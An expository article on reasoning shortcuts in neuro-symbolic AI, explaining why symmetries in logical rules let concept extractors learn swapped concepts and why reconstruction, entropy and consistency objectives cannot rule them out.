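# Why label-free objectives cannot rule out symmetry-preserving reasoning shortcuts

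## Concepts, rules and reasoning shortcuts

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit logical or arithmetic rules. A typical system is a two-stage classifier. First, a neural network identifies concepts in raw data, such as a photograph. Concepts are discrete, named properties like "red light" or "the digit 7". Fixed rules then turn the concepts into an answer. This design is appealing because people can write the rules in advance, check them, and trace any answer back to the concepts it was based on.

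These systems can learn to give the right answers using the wrong concepts, a failure researchers call a reasoning shortcut. It is hardest to remove when the rules treat two concepts alike, so that swapping them everywhere changes no answer. A model that swaps them still gets every training answer right, so training has no error to correct. Some remedies add an objective that needs no concept annotations: the model must reconstruct the input from its concepts, spread its predictions evenly over the concepts, or keep its predictions steady when the image changes slightly. These objectives can remove some shortcuts, but under fairly broad conditions a clean swap of two concepts' meanings scores exactly as well on them as the intended meanings do.

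### From input to answer

The standard exercise in the field is MNIST-Addition, where the task is to add two handwritten digits from the MNIST image collection. The input is a pair of images, say a 4 and a 5. A neural network called the concept extractor maps the images to concepts, here the pair (4, 5). The inference layer, written β, applies the rules to the concepts and outputs the answer, β(4, 5) = 9. The rules, also called the knowledge base, are ordinary addition in this task. Only the extractor is trained. Many versions use a shared extractor, meaning one network that processes each digit image separately.

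Real extractors output probabilities. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a July 2026 overview, give the example of a dashcam image for which the extractor assigns probability 0.9 to a red light, 0.2 to a pedestrian and 0.1 to a green light. The rule is that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the extractor treats the concepts as independent, the probability that the road has neither hazard is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the inference layer therefore outputs "stop" with probability 0.92. In general, for an input x and an answer y,

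p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over all concept vectors c with β(c) = y.

A concept vector is the list of all concept values for one input. Training adjusts the extractor to make p(y | x) as high as possible for the correct y. This probability is the sum of the probabilities of every concept vector that leads to the correct y, so moving probability from one of those vectors to another doesn't change it.

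DeepProbLog, probably the best-known system of this kind, works this way. Other systems turn the rules into a penalty during training, or replace true and false with degrees of truth. These differences matter when the extractor is unsure. When it puts all its probability on one concept vector, all these designs give the same answer as ordinary logic. A shortcut that maps each true concept vector to one wrong vector with certainty is therefore a shortcut for all of them.

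### What the labels cover

A task label is the correct final answer for a training input, such as 9 for the images above. A concept label records what the input shows, such as 4 for one image and 5 for the other. Training normally uses task labels and no concept labels, mainly because of cost. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes the driving dataset BDD-OIA, in which each scene has 21 yes-or-no concepts behind four possible actions. An annotator makes four judgements per frame to label the actions and another 21 to label the concepts.

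A label-free objective is a training term that uses no concept labels. In neuro-symbolic training, it is added to a main loss that still uses task labels. Some methods for language models use no labels at all, either for final answers or for intermediate steps.

Task labels only loosely constrain what a neuro-symbolic model's concepts mean, which is easy to overlook because the concepts have names. In a conventional logic program, a symbol called `red_light` means whatever the programmer uses it to mean, so its name and meaning agree. In a neuro-symbolic model, `red_light` is the name of one output of a neural network, and the training data determine which inputs activate it. Marconato and colleagues give an addition program with ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right. A network trained on sums alone may well use the left-hand symbols for the right-hand digit, since the sum,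 and therefore the accuracy, is the same. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) describes shortcuts as "invisible at the label level", even in predictors that are nearly perfect on the task.

### Exclusive-or and the flipped bits

The smallest useful example is exclusive-or (XOR), a rule that takes two bits and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which each input is a pair of handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and the task label is their XOR. The truth table below includes a second, incorrect reading of each input, with both bits flipped.

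| True bits | XOR | Both bits flipped | XOR of the flipped bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two XOR columns agree in every row because XOR depends only on whether the bits are equal, and flipping both doesn't change that. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 will therefore answer every question correctly. This happens even though the training data include all four combinations, the labels have no noise and the rule is exactly right. As van Krieken and colleagues put it, the two readings cannot be told apart without direct feedback on the digits.

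The definitions follow from this table. Write c for the true concept vector of an input and α(c) for the vector that the trained extractor outputs on it. The function α is the concept remapping. In the intended grounding each concept means what its name says, and α is the identity: α(c) = c. A reasoning shortcut is any other α for which

β(α(c)) = β(c) for every c that occurs in the training data.

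α can be a function only if each input shows its concepts unambiguously. This holds for legible digits but not for, say, a pedestrian behind a parked van. Marconato and colleagues also allow α(c) to be a probability distribution, defined as the extractor's average output over all inputs that show c. This covers a model that splits probability between two readings.

A symmetry of the rules is a one-to-one relabelling σ with β(σ(c)) = β(c) for every possible c, whether or not the training data contain it. Flipping both bits is a symmetry of XOR, but flipping only the first bit is not, because it changes all four answers. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) distinguishes relabellings that act identically at every position from those that may differ between positions. For XOR, both kinds give the same two symmetries, flipping neither bit and flipping both.

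Any symmetry other than the identity is a shortcut, provided the extractor is flexible enough to learn it. But two kinds of shortcut are not symmetries. One is collapse, as when a model outputs (0, 0) if the bits are equal and (0, 1) if they differ. This model gets every XOR answer right, but it merges four situations into two, so its α is not one-to-one and therefore not a symmetry.

The other comes from too little data. Marconato and colleagues consider a toy addition task with only two training examples, 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9. An extractor that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right, because 4 + 1 = 5 and 3 + 6 = 9. This mapping is one-to-one on these digits, but it is not a symmetry of addition, and two more examples are enough to rule it out. The example 5 + 5 = 10 forces the model to read 5 correctly, 5 + 3 = 8 then forces it to read 3 correctly, and the original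 examples do the same for 2 and 4. More examples can't rule out the XOR shortcut, because the table above already contains every possible example.

There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to map the four pairs of bits to pairs of bits. Two pairs have answer 0 and two have answer 1, so sixteen of these maps preserve every answer, since each pair can go to either of the two pairs with the same answer. One of the sixteen is the identity, and the other fifteen are shortcuts. Twelve of the shortcuts send different pairs to the same pair. The other three are symmetries: flipping both bits, swapping the first bit with the second, and doing both.

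A shared extractor has far fewer options, because it processes one image at a time and applies the same mapping to both. It can read the digits correctly, flip them, label every digit 0 or label every digit 1. The last two always give an XOR of 0, which is wrong for half the rows of the truth table, so the flip is the only shortcut.

The orbit of a grounding is the set of groundings that can be reached from it by applying the symmetries of the rules. For XOR, the orbit of the intended grounding has two members when the extractor is shared, the correct reading and the flipped one, and four when it is not. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) applies the same idea to single inputs, treating the concept assignments that a model can confuse as symmetry orbits. A grounding is identifiable if the objective and unlimited data determine it uniquely. Task labels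 cannot identify a grounding if its orbit has a second member that the extractor can learn.

Many other rules show the same pattern as XOR. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints that the rules impose. If a model only ever learns that the digits in two images must sum to 3, it can keep reading the 1 as a 2 and the 2 as a 1.

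### Pedestrians, red lights and an ambulance

If a model's answers are right, reasoning shortcuts don't matter as long as the rules and the kind of data stay fixed and nobody looks at the concepts. Marconato and colleagues say that shortcuts are not an issue for someone who wants only accurate answers that obey the rules. But people choose these models largely to reuse the concepts elsewhere and to read them as explanations, and both uses depend on what the concepts mean.

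The usual example is a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. The word "or" makes the rule symmetric, meaning that it stays the same when the two concepts are exchanged. The exchange swaps their values in the concept vector, so "red light, no pedestrian" becomes "pedestrian, no red light". A model can therefore output "red light" for pedestrians and "pedestrian" for red lights, and still stop every time it should.

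Training corrects some confusions. A model that recognises red lights but misses all pedestrians would drive on when a pedestrian is the only hazard. Training on the task label for that scene would correct this mistake, but it can't correct the exact swap, which never produces such an error.

The same extractor can also be used in an ambulance. In the version by Marconato and colleagues, the ambulance has one additional rule, which lets it ignore red lights in an emergency. It must still stop for people. The table shows what the swapped model does in all four situations.

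| On the road | Swapped model's concepts | Car, either model | Ambulance, intended concepts | Ambulance, swapped concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The swap does not change the car's action in any row. In the ambulance, it causes errors in two rows, even though the new rule is correct and the extractor behaves as before. The ambulance waits at a red light it could have crossed, and it drives at the pedestrian. A model that merges the concepts by outputting "red light" for either hazard crosses red lights correctly but also drives at the pedestrian.

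Swapping the concepts also causes less obvious harms. When the car stops for a pedestrian, the swapped model's explanation is a red light that isn't there. An engineer may also want a formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians, and that proof has to rely on the model's own pedestrian concept. With the concepts swapped, the proof would be valid, but it would be about red lights. In practice, models trained on real dashcam footage do learn poor concepts even when their driving decisions are much better.

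### Where the argument came from

Builders of neuro-symbolic systems had run into the symptom since about 2018, usually as a nuisance in individual benchmarks. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, by Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, introduced the term "reasoning shortcut" in February 2023. The paper studies models that learn several tasks in sequence. In one example, the model must decide whether two objects have the same colour. The first task has only grey and red objects, and the second only green and blue. A model can map the four colours to two concepts and still be right on both tasks. The mistake shows only when a later task pairs, for instance, a red object with a green one.

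In a short note from March 2023, *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini asked how many different concept remappings reach the best possible training loss, rather than treating wrong concepts as accidents of training. They concluded that task labels recover the true concepts only if each label follows from exactly one concept vector, which is rarely the case. They also found that adding a reconstruction term lowers the number of remappings but in general leaves more than one. When they trained small networks on the XOR of three bits, with and without reconstruction, both runs reached an optimal solution but learned the wrong concepts. This was a toy experiment, as they acknowledged, and later work took up the counting argument.

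In a NeurIPS paper later that year, Marconato and colleagues developed the note into a theory. They define a shortcut as a concept distribution that fits the training data as well as possible but differs from the true one. They name four things that determine how many shortcuts a task has: the rules, the combinations of concepts that occur in the data, the training objective and the architecture of the extractor. Of these, a label-free objective changes only the training objective.

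The July 2026 overview in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) brings together results from the previous three years. It connects them to the symbol grounding problem in cognitive science, which Stevan Harnad posed in 1990 and which concerns how symbols get their meaning. Harnad distinguished discrimination, which is giving different things different symbols, from identification, which is giving each thing the right symbol. Marconato and colleagues describe reasoning shortcuts as discrimination without identification. For example, the flipped XOR model separates 0s from 1s without error but labels the 0s as 1s and the 1s as 0s.

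## Why a symmetry in the rules leaves the intended meanings undetermined

The truth table for XOR covers only an extractor that is certain of its concepts. Extractors in training are rarely certain, and the training loss depends on their probabilities. A proof that the flipped reading has the same loss as the correct one therefore has to cover every output an extractor can produce. The proof works for any rules that have a symmetry.

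### Every answer keeps its probability

Let f(c | x) be the probability that extractor f gives to concept vector c on input x. Let σ be a symmetry of the rules, meaning that β(σ(c)) = β(c) for every c. Let σ∘f be the extractor that runs f and then relabels the result with σ. On any input, σ∘f gives σ(c) the same probability that f gives c.

Suppose an input shows a 0 and a 1, the extractor is fairly sure of this, and σ flips both bits.

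| Concept vector | XOR | Probability under f | Probability under σ∘f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The answer 1 has probability 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80 under f and 0.10 + 0.70 = 0.80 under σ∘f.

In general, the probability of an answer y under σ∘f is the sum of (σ∘f)(c′ | x) over all vectors c′ with β(c′) = y. Because σ is one-to-one, each c′ equals σ(c) for exactly one c, and (σ∘f)(σ(c) | x) = f(c | x). Therefore

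p(y | x) under σ∘f

= Σ f(c | x), summed over all c with β(σ(c)) = y

= Σ f(c | x), summed over all c with β(c) = y

= p(y | x) under f.

Only the step from the second line to the third uses the symmetry. No step assumes that f is accurate, that x comes from the training set or that y is the correct answer. The two extractors therefore have the same loss at every stage of training and the same accuracy on test data, even if annotators have mislabelled some of the inputs.

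This is also why exhaustive, noiseless data cannot help. The training loss is an average with one term per example, and each term is the same for both extractors, including any term that a new example adds.

Systems based on fuzzy logic need an extra check because they replace the sum with operations on degrees of truth. Marconato and colleagues point out in the JAIR overview that two logically equivalent ways of writing a rule can then give different results. A rule that is symmetric in ordinary logic may become asymmetric when the extractor is unsure. A fully confident model still scores the same as its flipped copy, because fuzzy systems built from the standard operators agree with ordinary logic when every degree of truth is 0 or 1.

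### Adding other objectives

A label-free objective adds a term R(f) to the task loss, and this term could break the tie. It fails to do so if it, too, has the same value for f and σ∘f. Let F be the set of extractors that the network can represent, and suppose that σ meets three conditions:

1. The rules are symmetric: β(σ(c)) = β(c) for every concept vector c.
2. The objective is symmetric: R(σ∘f) = R(f) for every added term R and every f in F.
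3. The model class is closed under the swap: whenever F contains f, it also contains σ∘f.

Then f and σ∘f have the same total loss for every f in F. The first condition makes the task losses equal, the second makes the added terms equal, and the third ensures that the network can represent σ∘f. If a term has trainable parts of its own, such as a decoder that rebuilds the image from the concepts, R(f) is the lowest value obtainable by adjusting those parts with f held fixed.

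Applying two such relabellings in a row, or undoing one, gives another relabelling that meets the conditions. The best solutions therefore come in sets whose members can be relabelled into one another. If the intended grounding minimises the loss, so does every grounding that these relabellings can produce from it. These groundings form the full orbit of the intended grounding when all symmetries of the rules meet the second and third conditions, and a smaller orbit when only some do.

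If a swap leaves every objective unchanged, it also leaves any weighted sum of them unchanged, so combining them doesn't exclude it. Switching the terms on one after another during training doesn't help either. A combination can help when different terms exclude different swaps. In XOR, for example, a network that reads both images at once can exchange the two positions as well as flip the bits. One term might compare the share of 1s among the predicted bits with a known share of 30%, which excludes the flip but not the exchange. Another might penalise the model if its first concept changes when someone replaces only the right-hand image, which excludes the exchange but not the flip. Each term alone leaves two one-to-one groundings, and together they leave only the intended one. Excluding the flip still depends on the known share, which is a fact about the concepts that the task labels don't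 contain.

The conclusion needs all three conditions. The first fails for the flip if the task uses the sum of the two bits instead of XOR, because (0, 0) has sum 0 and (1, 1) has sum 2. The second fails if the loss includes even one concept label. If an image shows a 0 and the model gives "0" a probability of 0.9, the standard logarithmic loss on that label is −ln 0.9, about 0.11. The flipped model gives "0" a probability of 0.1, so its loss is −ln 0.1, about 2.3. The third fails if the engineers freeze the part of the network that names the digits, so that training cannot rename them.

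Breaking the tie doesn't guarantee that the intended grounding scores best. If the engineers in the example above believed that 70% of the bits were 1s when the true share was 30%, their extra term would favour the flipped model. Shortcuts that are not symmetries, such as collapse, can also remain after the symmetric ones have been eliminated.

### How often training finds the intended grounding

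When two groundings have the same loss, the loss does not determine which one a training run will reach. If σ only renames concept values, a bias towards simpler networks does not favour the intended grounding either. A digit classifier typically ends in a layer with ten rows of weights, one for each digit, and reordering those rows turns f into σ∘f. The relabelled network contains the same numbers in a different order, so it is exactly as complex as the original. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, has the same value for both.

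The same observation limits how often training can succeed. When the initial weights in these rows are drawn independently at random from a single distribution, as they commonly are, a starting point and its reordered copy are equally likely. If gradient descent runs from both, on the same examples in the same order, with a loss that meets the three conditions, the second run is a reordered copy of the first after every step. So for each run that ends at the intended grounding, an equally likely run ends at the relabelled one.

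If the orbit has m members, this gives m equally likely outcomes, and a single run can end in only one of them. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, and therefore

P(training reaches the intended grounding) ≤ 1/m.

The probability can be lower than 1/m because in some runs the model collapses the concepts or never learns the task. The argument also holds for Adam and other optimisers that update every weight by the same formula.

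With XOR and a shared extractor, m is 2, so at most half of all runs should learn to read the digits correctly. If the true rate is one half, the chance of at least 18 successes in 20 independent runs is about 1 in 5,000. Such a result would be good reason to think that one of the assumptions had failed, for instance because the network started from weights pretrained on labelled digits.

### Counting the shortcuts

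It is also possible to count all the deterministic remappings that preserve the answers, whether or not they are symmetries. Marconato and colleagues derived the formula in their March 2023 note. Let S_y be the set of concept vectors that give the answer y, and |S_y| the number of vectors in it. A remapping keeps the answer y correct if it sends every member of S_y to some member of S_y. There are |S_y| vectors to send and |S_y| possible destinations for each, which makes |S_y|^|S_y| possibilities. The choices for different answers are independent, so the total is the product

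∏ |S_y|^|S_y|, taken over all answers y.

In a one-to-one remapping, no two vectors share a destination. The first vector in S_y has |S_y| options, the next has one fewer, and so on, which gives ∏ |S_y|! remappings instead. These one-to-one maps are exactly the symmetries of the rules. Both totals include the identity, so the number of shortcuts is one less than the total in each case.

| Rule | Concept vectors per answer | Answer-preserving maps | One-to-one maps |
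|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × first bit + second bit | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR of two bits | 2, 2 | 16 | 4 |
| Pedestrian or red light | 1, 3 | 27 | 6 |
| XOR of three bits | 4, 4 | 65,536 | 576 |
| Sum of two digits from 0 to 9 | from 1 to 10 | about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ | about 1.2 × 10⁴⁹ |

For two-bit XOR the product is 2² × 2² = 16, matching the earlier direct count. In the first row, each answer comes from only one concept vector, so no shortcut exists.

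The formula assumes that every concept vector occurs in the training data. If the pair (1, 1) never occurred in the XOR data, a remapping could send it to any of the four vectors, and the count would rise to 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32. Adding examples of (1, 1) brings the count back to 16, and further examples don't reduce it. In their NeurIPS paper, Marconato and colleagues gave a more general count. They included only the remappings a given extractor can learn and tested them only on the concept vectors that occur.

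The other assumption is that the extractor can learn any remapping of whole concept vectors, which explains the very large figures for digit addition. An extractor shared between the two images has no shortcuts on the complete version of that task. Two images of the digit d have the sum 2d, and because the extractor maps both to the same digit, that digit must be d.

The bound on training also depends on the type of network. For three-bit XOR, the orbit has 576 members if the network has one output for each of the eight concept vectors, because reordering those outputs can produce any of the symmetries. Many networks instead have one output per bit. Reordering these outputs or reversing their signs can permute the three bits in 6 ways and flip an even number of them in 4 ways, which makes 24 symmetries. Training from a random initialisation is equally likely to reach each of these 24 groundings,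 so the bound is 1/24. The remaining 552 also give correct answers, but they need a different computation inside the network, so a bias towards simpler functions could affect how often each occurs.

### Mixtures of shortcuts

An extractor need not commit to one reading. Suppose it gives the correct reading a weight of λ and the swapped one a weight of 1 − λ:

g(c | x) = λ f(c | x) + (1 − λ) (σ∘f)(c | x).

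The probability of an answer is a sum of concept probabilities, so if two readings both give an answer probability p(y | x), mixing them with weights λ and 1 − λ gives λ p(y | x) + (1 − λ) p(y | x) = p(y | x). If both readings are optimal, every mixture of them is also optimal. For an XOR input that shows 0 and 1, an extractor can put half its probability on (0, 1) and half on (1, 0). The answer is then 1 with certainty, although the extractor's output does not identify which digit is which. The same calculation applies to any answer-preserving remappings, including collapses, so a task with two deterministic solutions has infinitely many solutions.

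The extractor must be able to represent the mixture, though. An extractor that treats the two bits as independent can represent both pure readings but not the even mixture. If it gives each bit a 0.5 probability of being 1, all four vectors have probability 0.25, and the answer 1 has a probability of only 0.5. A fuzzy system can have a similar problem. If both bits have a degree of truth of 0.5, the formula "the first and not the second, or the second and not the first" has a degree of about 0.44 in the commonly used product logic, far below the maximum of 1.

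For probabilistic systems the converse also holds. Marconato and colleagues observed in the March 2023 note that every optimal solution is a mixture of deterministic ones, so removing the deterministic shortcuts removes all the others too. In the JAIR overview, Marconato and colleagues present a more general version of this result, due to Bortolotti and colleagues, which requires a property called extremality. Mixing two concept vectors that lead to different answers must never make any answer more probable than it was for the better of the two vectors alone. Under this condition, if there are no deterministic shortcuts, any model with the maximum label likelihood has found the intended concepts.

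### Non-identifiability and unbounded concept error

The overview also contains a non-identifiability result that is not stated in terms of symmetry. Marconato and colleagues assume that the labels depend on the input only through the true concepts and the rules, that the extractor can represent any function from inputs to concept distributions, and that data are unlimited. A model then reaches the maximum likelihood exactly when its label probabilities match the true ones on almost all inputs. As a corollary, if the rules turn two different concept distributions into the same label distribution, the maximum likelihood does not determine the extractor. The proof constructs another extractor that outputs the second distribution wherever the true extractor outputs the first, which leaves all the label probabilities unchanged.

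The condition is easy to meet, because most tasks have far fewer answers than concept vectors. In the driving dataset BDD-OIA, the 21 concepts allow 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, combinations, while the four actions allow only 16. The traffic rules exclude some concept combinations, but far too few to leave only one per answer.

With an unrestricted extractor, the corollary and the invariance lemma cover the same rules, even though the corollary needs only two concept vectors with the same answer. This is because exchanging two such vectors and leaving all the others unchanged is a symmetry. For the rule "stop for a pedestrian or a red light", one such symmetry exchanges "red light only" with "both" and leaves "pedestrian only" unchanged. An unrestricted extractor can learn this exchange, though few people would think of it as a symmetry of traffic rules. The corollary concerns only label likelihood,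 so an extra training term might remove the second solution. The lemma adds to the corollary by identifying training terms that cannot remove it.

*A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He and Li, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from learning theory. It turns each task into a constraint satisfaction problem whose solutions are the readings of the concepts that fit the task. The task is learnable if there is exactly one solution and unlearnable otherwise. The paper also shows that, as the amount of data grows, the expected concept error depends on how much the solutions disagree. For XOR with a shared extractor, the two solutions disagree about every image.

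*Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) defines a "shortcut risk" to measure how wrong a model's concepts can be while its answers remain perfect. This risk is the loss on the true concepts minus the loss on the task labels. The loss on the concepts is the average of −ln f(c | x), where c is the true concept vector. The paper also defines the complexity of the rules, D, as the average number of concept vectors that a task label excludes. If there are C concept vectors in total, D is at most C − 1, and it reaches this value only if every label leaves a single vector. In two-bit XOR, each label excludes two of the four vectors, so D is 2, one short of the maximum.

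Their theorem states that if D is less than C − 1 and the extractor can represent every mapping from inputs to concepts, then it can have zero label loss and arbitrarily large concept loss. In XOR, for example, suppose the extractor gives probability ε to the true vector and 1 − ε to the flipped one. Both vectors lead to the correct answer, so the label loss is zero for every ε. The concept loss is −ln ε, which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. It is 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 13.8 for ε = 0.000001.

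"Unbounded" refers to this logarithmic loss, which grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in a wrong concept. The share of wrong concepts can't exceed 100%, and in the XOR example it is already 100% at ε = 0.01. The published proof uses an extractor that is wrong on every input, but some rules don't allow this. For example, under the pedestrian-or-red-light rule, "go" is correct only when there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light, so a model with perfect answers must read those scenes correctly. The theorem still holds, because the average loss is infinite whenever the model gives zero probability to the true concepts on an appreciable share of inputs.

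Yang and colleagues then show that the shortcut risk is bounded if the extractor is restricted, and they consider two restrictions. The first, label smoothness, limits the model's confidence by requiring that, on any input, the highest concept probability be at most η times the lowest. This caps the loss but still allows the swap. With η = 9, an XOR extractor can put 0.75 on one vector and 1/12 on each of the other three. The correct answer then has a probability of 10/12 whether the favoured vector is the true one or the flipped one. Relabelling the outputs changes neither the highest nor the lowest probability, so the restricted model class is still closed under the swap, as the lemma requires.

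The second restriction, which represents pretraining on annotated data, limits the probability of each wrong concept vector to at most ε. For XOR with ε = 0.1, the true vector therefore has probability at least 0.7. The flipped copy of such an extractor would give at least 0.7 to a wrong vector, so the restriction excludes it and the tie disappears. Unlike the limit on confidence, this restriction refers to the true concepts of each input, and a model can meet it only if it gets information about those concepts from a source other than the task labels.

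## What reconstruction, entropy and consistency objectives rule out

Engineers who want better concepts but can't pay for annotations usually add one of three kinds of term to the task loss. A reconstruction term rewards concepts from which a second network can rebuild the input. An entropy term controls how the model spreads its probability over the concepts. A consistency term rewards outputs that agree, for instance across two versions of one photograph. All three can remove some reasoning shortcuts. But the task loss is the same for an extractor f and its relabelled copy σ∘f, so a term removes the symmetry σ only if its value differs between f and σ∘f.

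We can settle most cases by replacing each distinct concept vector in the model's output with its own arbitrary token, such as A for (0, 0) and B for (0, 1). If we can still compute the objective term from the tokens alone, every one-to-one relabelling of the vectors leaves it unchanged, because relabelling only changes which vector each token stands for.

### Reconstruction

Reconstruction needs a decoder, a network d that takes a concept vector c and gives each possible input x a probability d(x | c). The added loss is

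R(f, d) = −Σ f(c | x) ln d(x | c),

summed over all concept vectors c and averaged over the training inputs x. Suppose for now that an image depends only on its concepts, so that all 4s look the same. The loss is then zero only if every vector that the extractor outputs for x decodes to x with certainty, and so two different images can't share a vector.

An XOR model that outputs (0, 0) whenever the bits are equal breaks this condition. The right image for the code (0, 0) is sometimes a pair of 0s and sometimes a pair of 1s. If both are equally common, the best possible decoder gives each a probability of one half, so the reconstruction loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, on each of these images.

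Perfect reconstruction therefore leaves only the one-to-one remappings. This lowers the number of deterministic solutions from ∏ |S_y|^|S_y| to ∏ |S_y|!, as Marconato and colleagues showed in their March 2023 note.

Their example is three-bit parity, the XOR of three bits. Four of the eight vectors have an even number of 1s (000, 011, 101 and 110) and the other four have an odd number. With task labels alone, each even vector can map to any of the four even ones, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings. The odd vectors also have 256, so there are 256 × 256 = 65,536 in total. With perfect reconstruction, no two vectors can map to the same one, so each group has only 4! = 24 possible mappings and the total falls to 24 × 24 = 576.

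Reconstruction therefore removes 99.1% of the maps, but all of those are collapses. The rule's 576 symmetries remain, and 575 of them are shortcuts. For a network with one output per concept vector, a randomly initialised run had at most a 1/576 chance of reaching the intended grounding without reconstruction, and the same bound holds with it if the decoder also starts from random weights. Similarly, reconstruction reduces the maps for the pedestrian-or-red-light rule from 27 to six, but one of the six is the exact swap of the two hazards.

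The swap survives because the decoder can undo it. Let d′ be the decoder that treats the code σ(c) as d treats c, so that d′(x | σ(c)) = d(x | c). Then

−Σ (σ∘f)(σ(c) | x) ln d′(x | σ(c)) = −Σ f(c | x) ln d(x | c).

The pair (σ∘f, d′) has the same loss as (f, d). In the XOR example, the flipped extractor outputs 1 for an image of a 0, and its decoder draws a 0 when it receives a 1. If each concept value has its own input to the decoder, d′ has the same weights as d with some columns reordered, so a penalty on large weights can't distinguish the two either.

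Reconstruction does remove mixtures of shortcuts if every concept vector occurs in the data. Each true vector then needs at least one code that no other vector uses, and each answer has exactly as many codes as true vectors, so each vector gets only one. If some vectors never occur, their absence leaves spare codes. For example, if the bits (1, 1) never occur in the XOR data, an extractor can split its probability between (0, 0) and (1, 1) when the true bits are (0, 0) and still reconstruct every image.

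Gaps also allow other shortcuts. The toy task with the examples 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9 has a shortcut that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 5 and 5 as 4. Reconstruction excludes this shortcut because it gives 2 and 5 the same code. Marconato and colleagues point out in the JAIR overview that reconstruction doesn't exclude the one-to-one shortcut described earlier, which reads 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 instead.

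Two 4s written by different people look different, and a decoder that receives only the digit can't reproduce the handwriting. In their NeurIPS paper, Marconato and colleagues therefore let the encoder output extra variables z for style and use a decoder d(x | c, z). Their proof that distinct concepts get distinct codes assumes that the networks separate style from content. If z also records which digit the image shows, a model can label every digit 0 and still reconstruct every image perfectly, so the reconstruction term rules out no shortcuts.

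Reconstruction is also difficult in traffic scenes, because rebuilding a pedestrian from a dashcam frame requires separating the person from the background. The JAIR overview suggests using extra information, such as bounding boxes, to do this. *Right for the Right Reasons*, an October 2025 paper on another remedy, found reconstruction and entropy terms useful only in limited settings.

A decoder that can't adapt breaks the tie. Suppose engineers train it beforehand to draw a 4 for the code 4, then freeze it. A swapped extractor makes it draw the wrong images, which raises the loss. But the frozen decoder contains the correspondence between names and images, which someone had to supply during training.

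More relabellings preserve the answers when a model learns its inference layer along with its concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) analyses this setting. The learned rules can undo a relabelling σ, just as the decoder does, by mapping σ(c) to the answer the old rules gave for c. With two bits, all 24 one-to-one relabellings can then give the same answers, whereas only the four symmetries of XOR do so when the rules are fixed.

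### Why renaming counts as success elsewhere

Researchers in unsupervised representation learning met a similar obstacle earlier, when trying to recover the hidden factors behind a set of images, such as an object's position and colour, without labels. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2018) proved that this is impossible in general. For any two or more independent continuous factors z, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) depends on every component of z.

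The easiest case is two independent standard normal variables, z₁ and z₂. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which are also independent standard normal variables. An image generator that rotates this new pair back before using it produces the same images with the same probabilities as one that uses the original pair directly, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which pair is the real one.

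Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some of the models were good, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without ground-truth labels.

The proof resembles the one for reconstruction, since in both cases the generator or decoder undoes a change to the hidden variables. The two fields define success differently. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the usual standard, which requires each learned variable to match one true variable, up to a reordering of the variables and an invertible function of each. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that its concepts are identifiable in this sense. A model that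 swaps "pedestrian" and "red light" also meets this standard.

When concepts are discrete, the ambiguity this standard leaves can be counted. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, study how to infer hidden yes-or-no variables, such as a student's skills, from observed results, such as test answers. At one stage of their proof, any permutation of the hidden states is still possible. With three skills there are eight states and 8! = 40,320 permutations. They then assume that each question depends on only some of the skills, and that the questions for one skill never include all the questions for another. This leaves only the 3! × 2³ = 48 permutations that reorder the skills, swap "has it" with "lacks it" for some of them, or do both.

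Zhang and colleagues remove the exchanges by assuming that students who have all the skills for a question do better on it than students who don't. That leaves the six reorderings, which they accept as unavoidable. The assumption works because it constrains the names, tying the value 1 to higher scores.

If the task were three-bit parity, its labels would cut the 48 possibilities to 24, since flipping an odd number of bits changes the answer. The labels couldn't rule out any of the six reorderings, because parity doesn't depend on the order of the bits. So even with a strong identifiability theorem, five of the six reorderings would be shortcuts.

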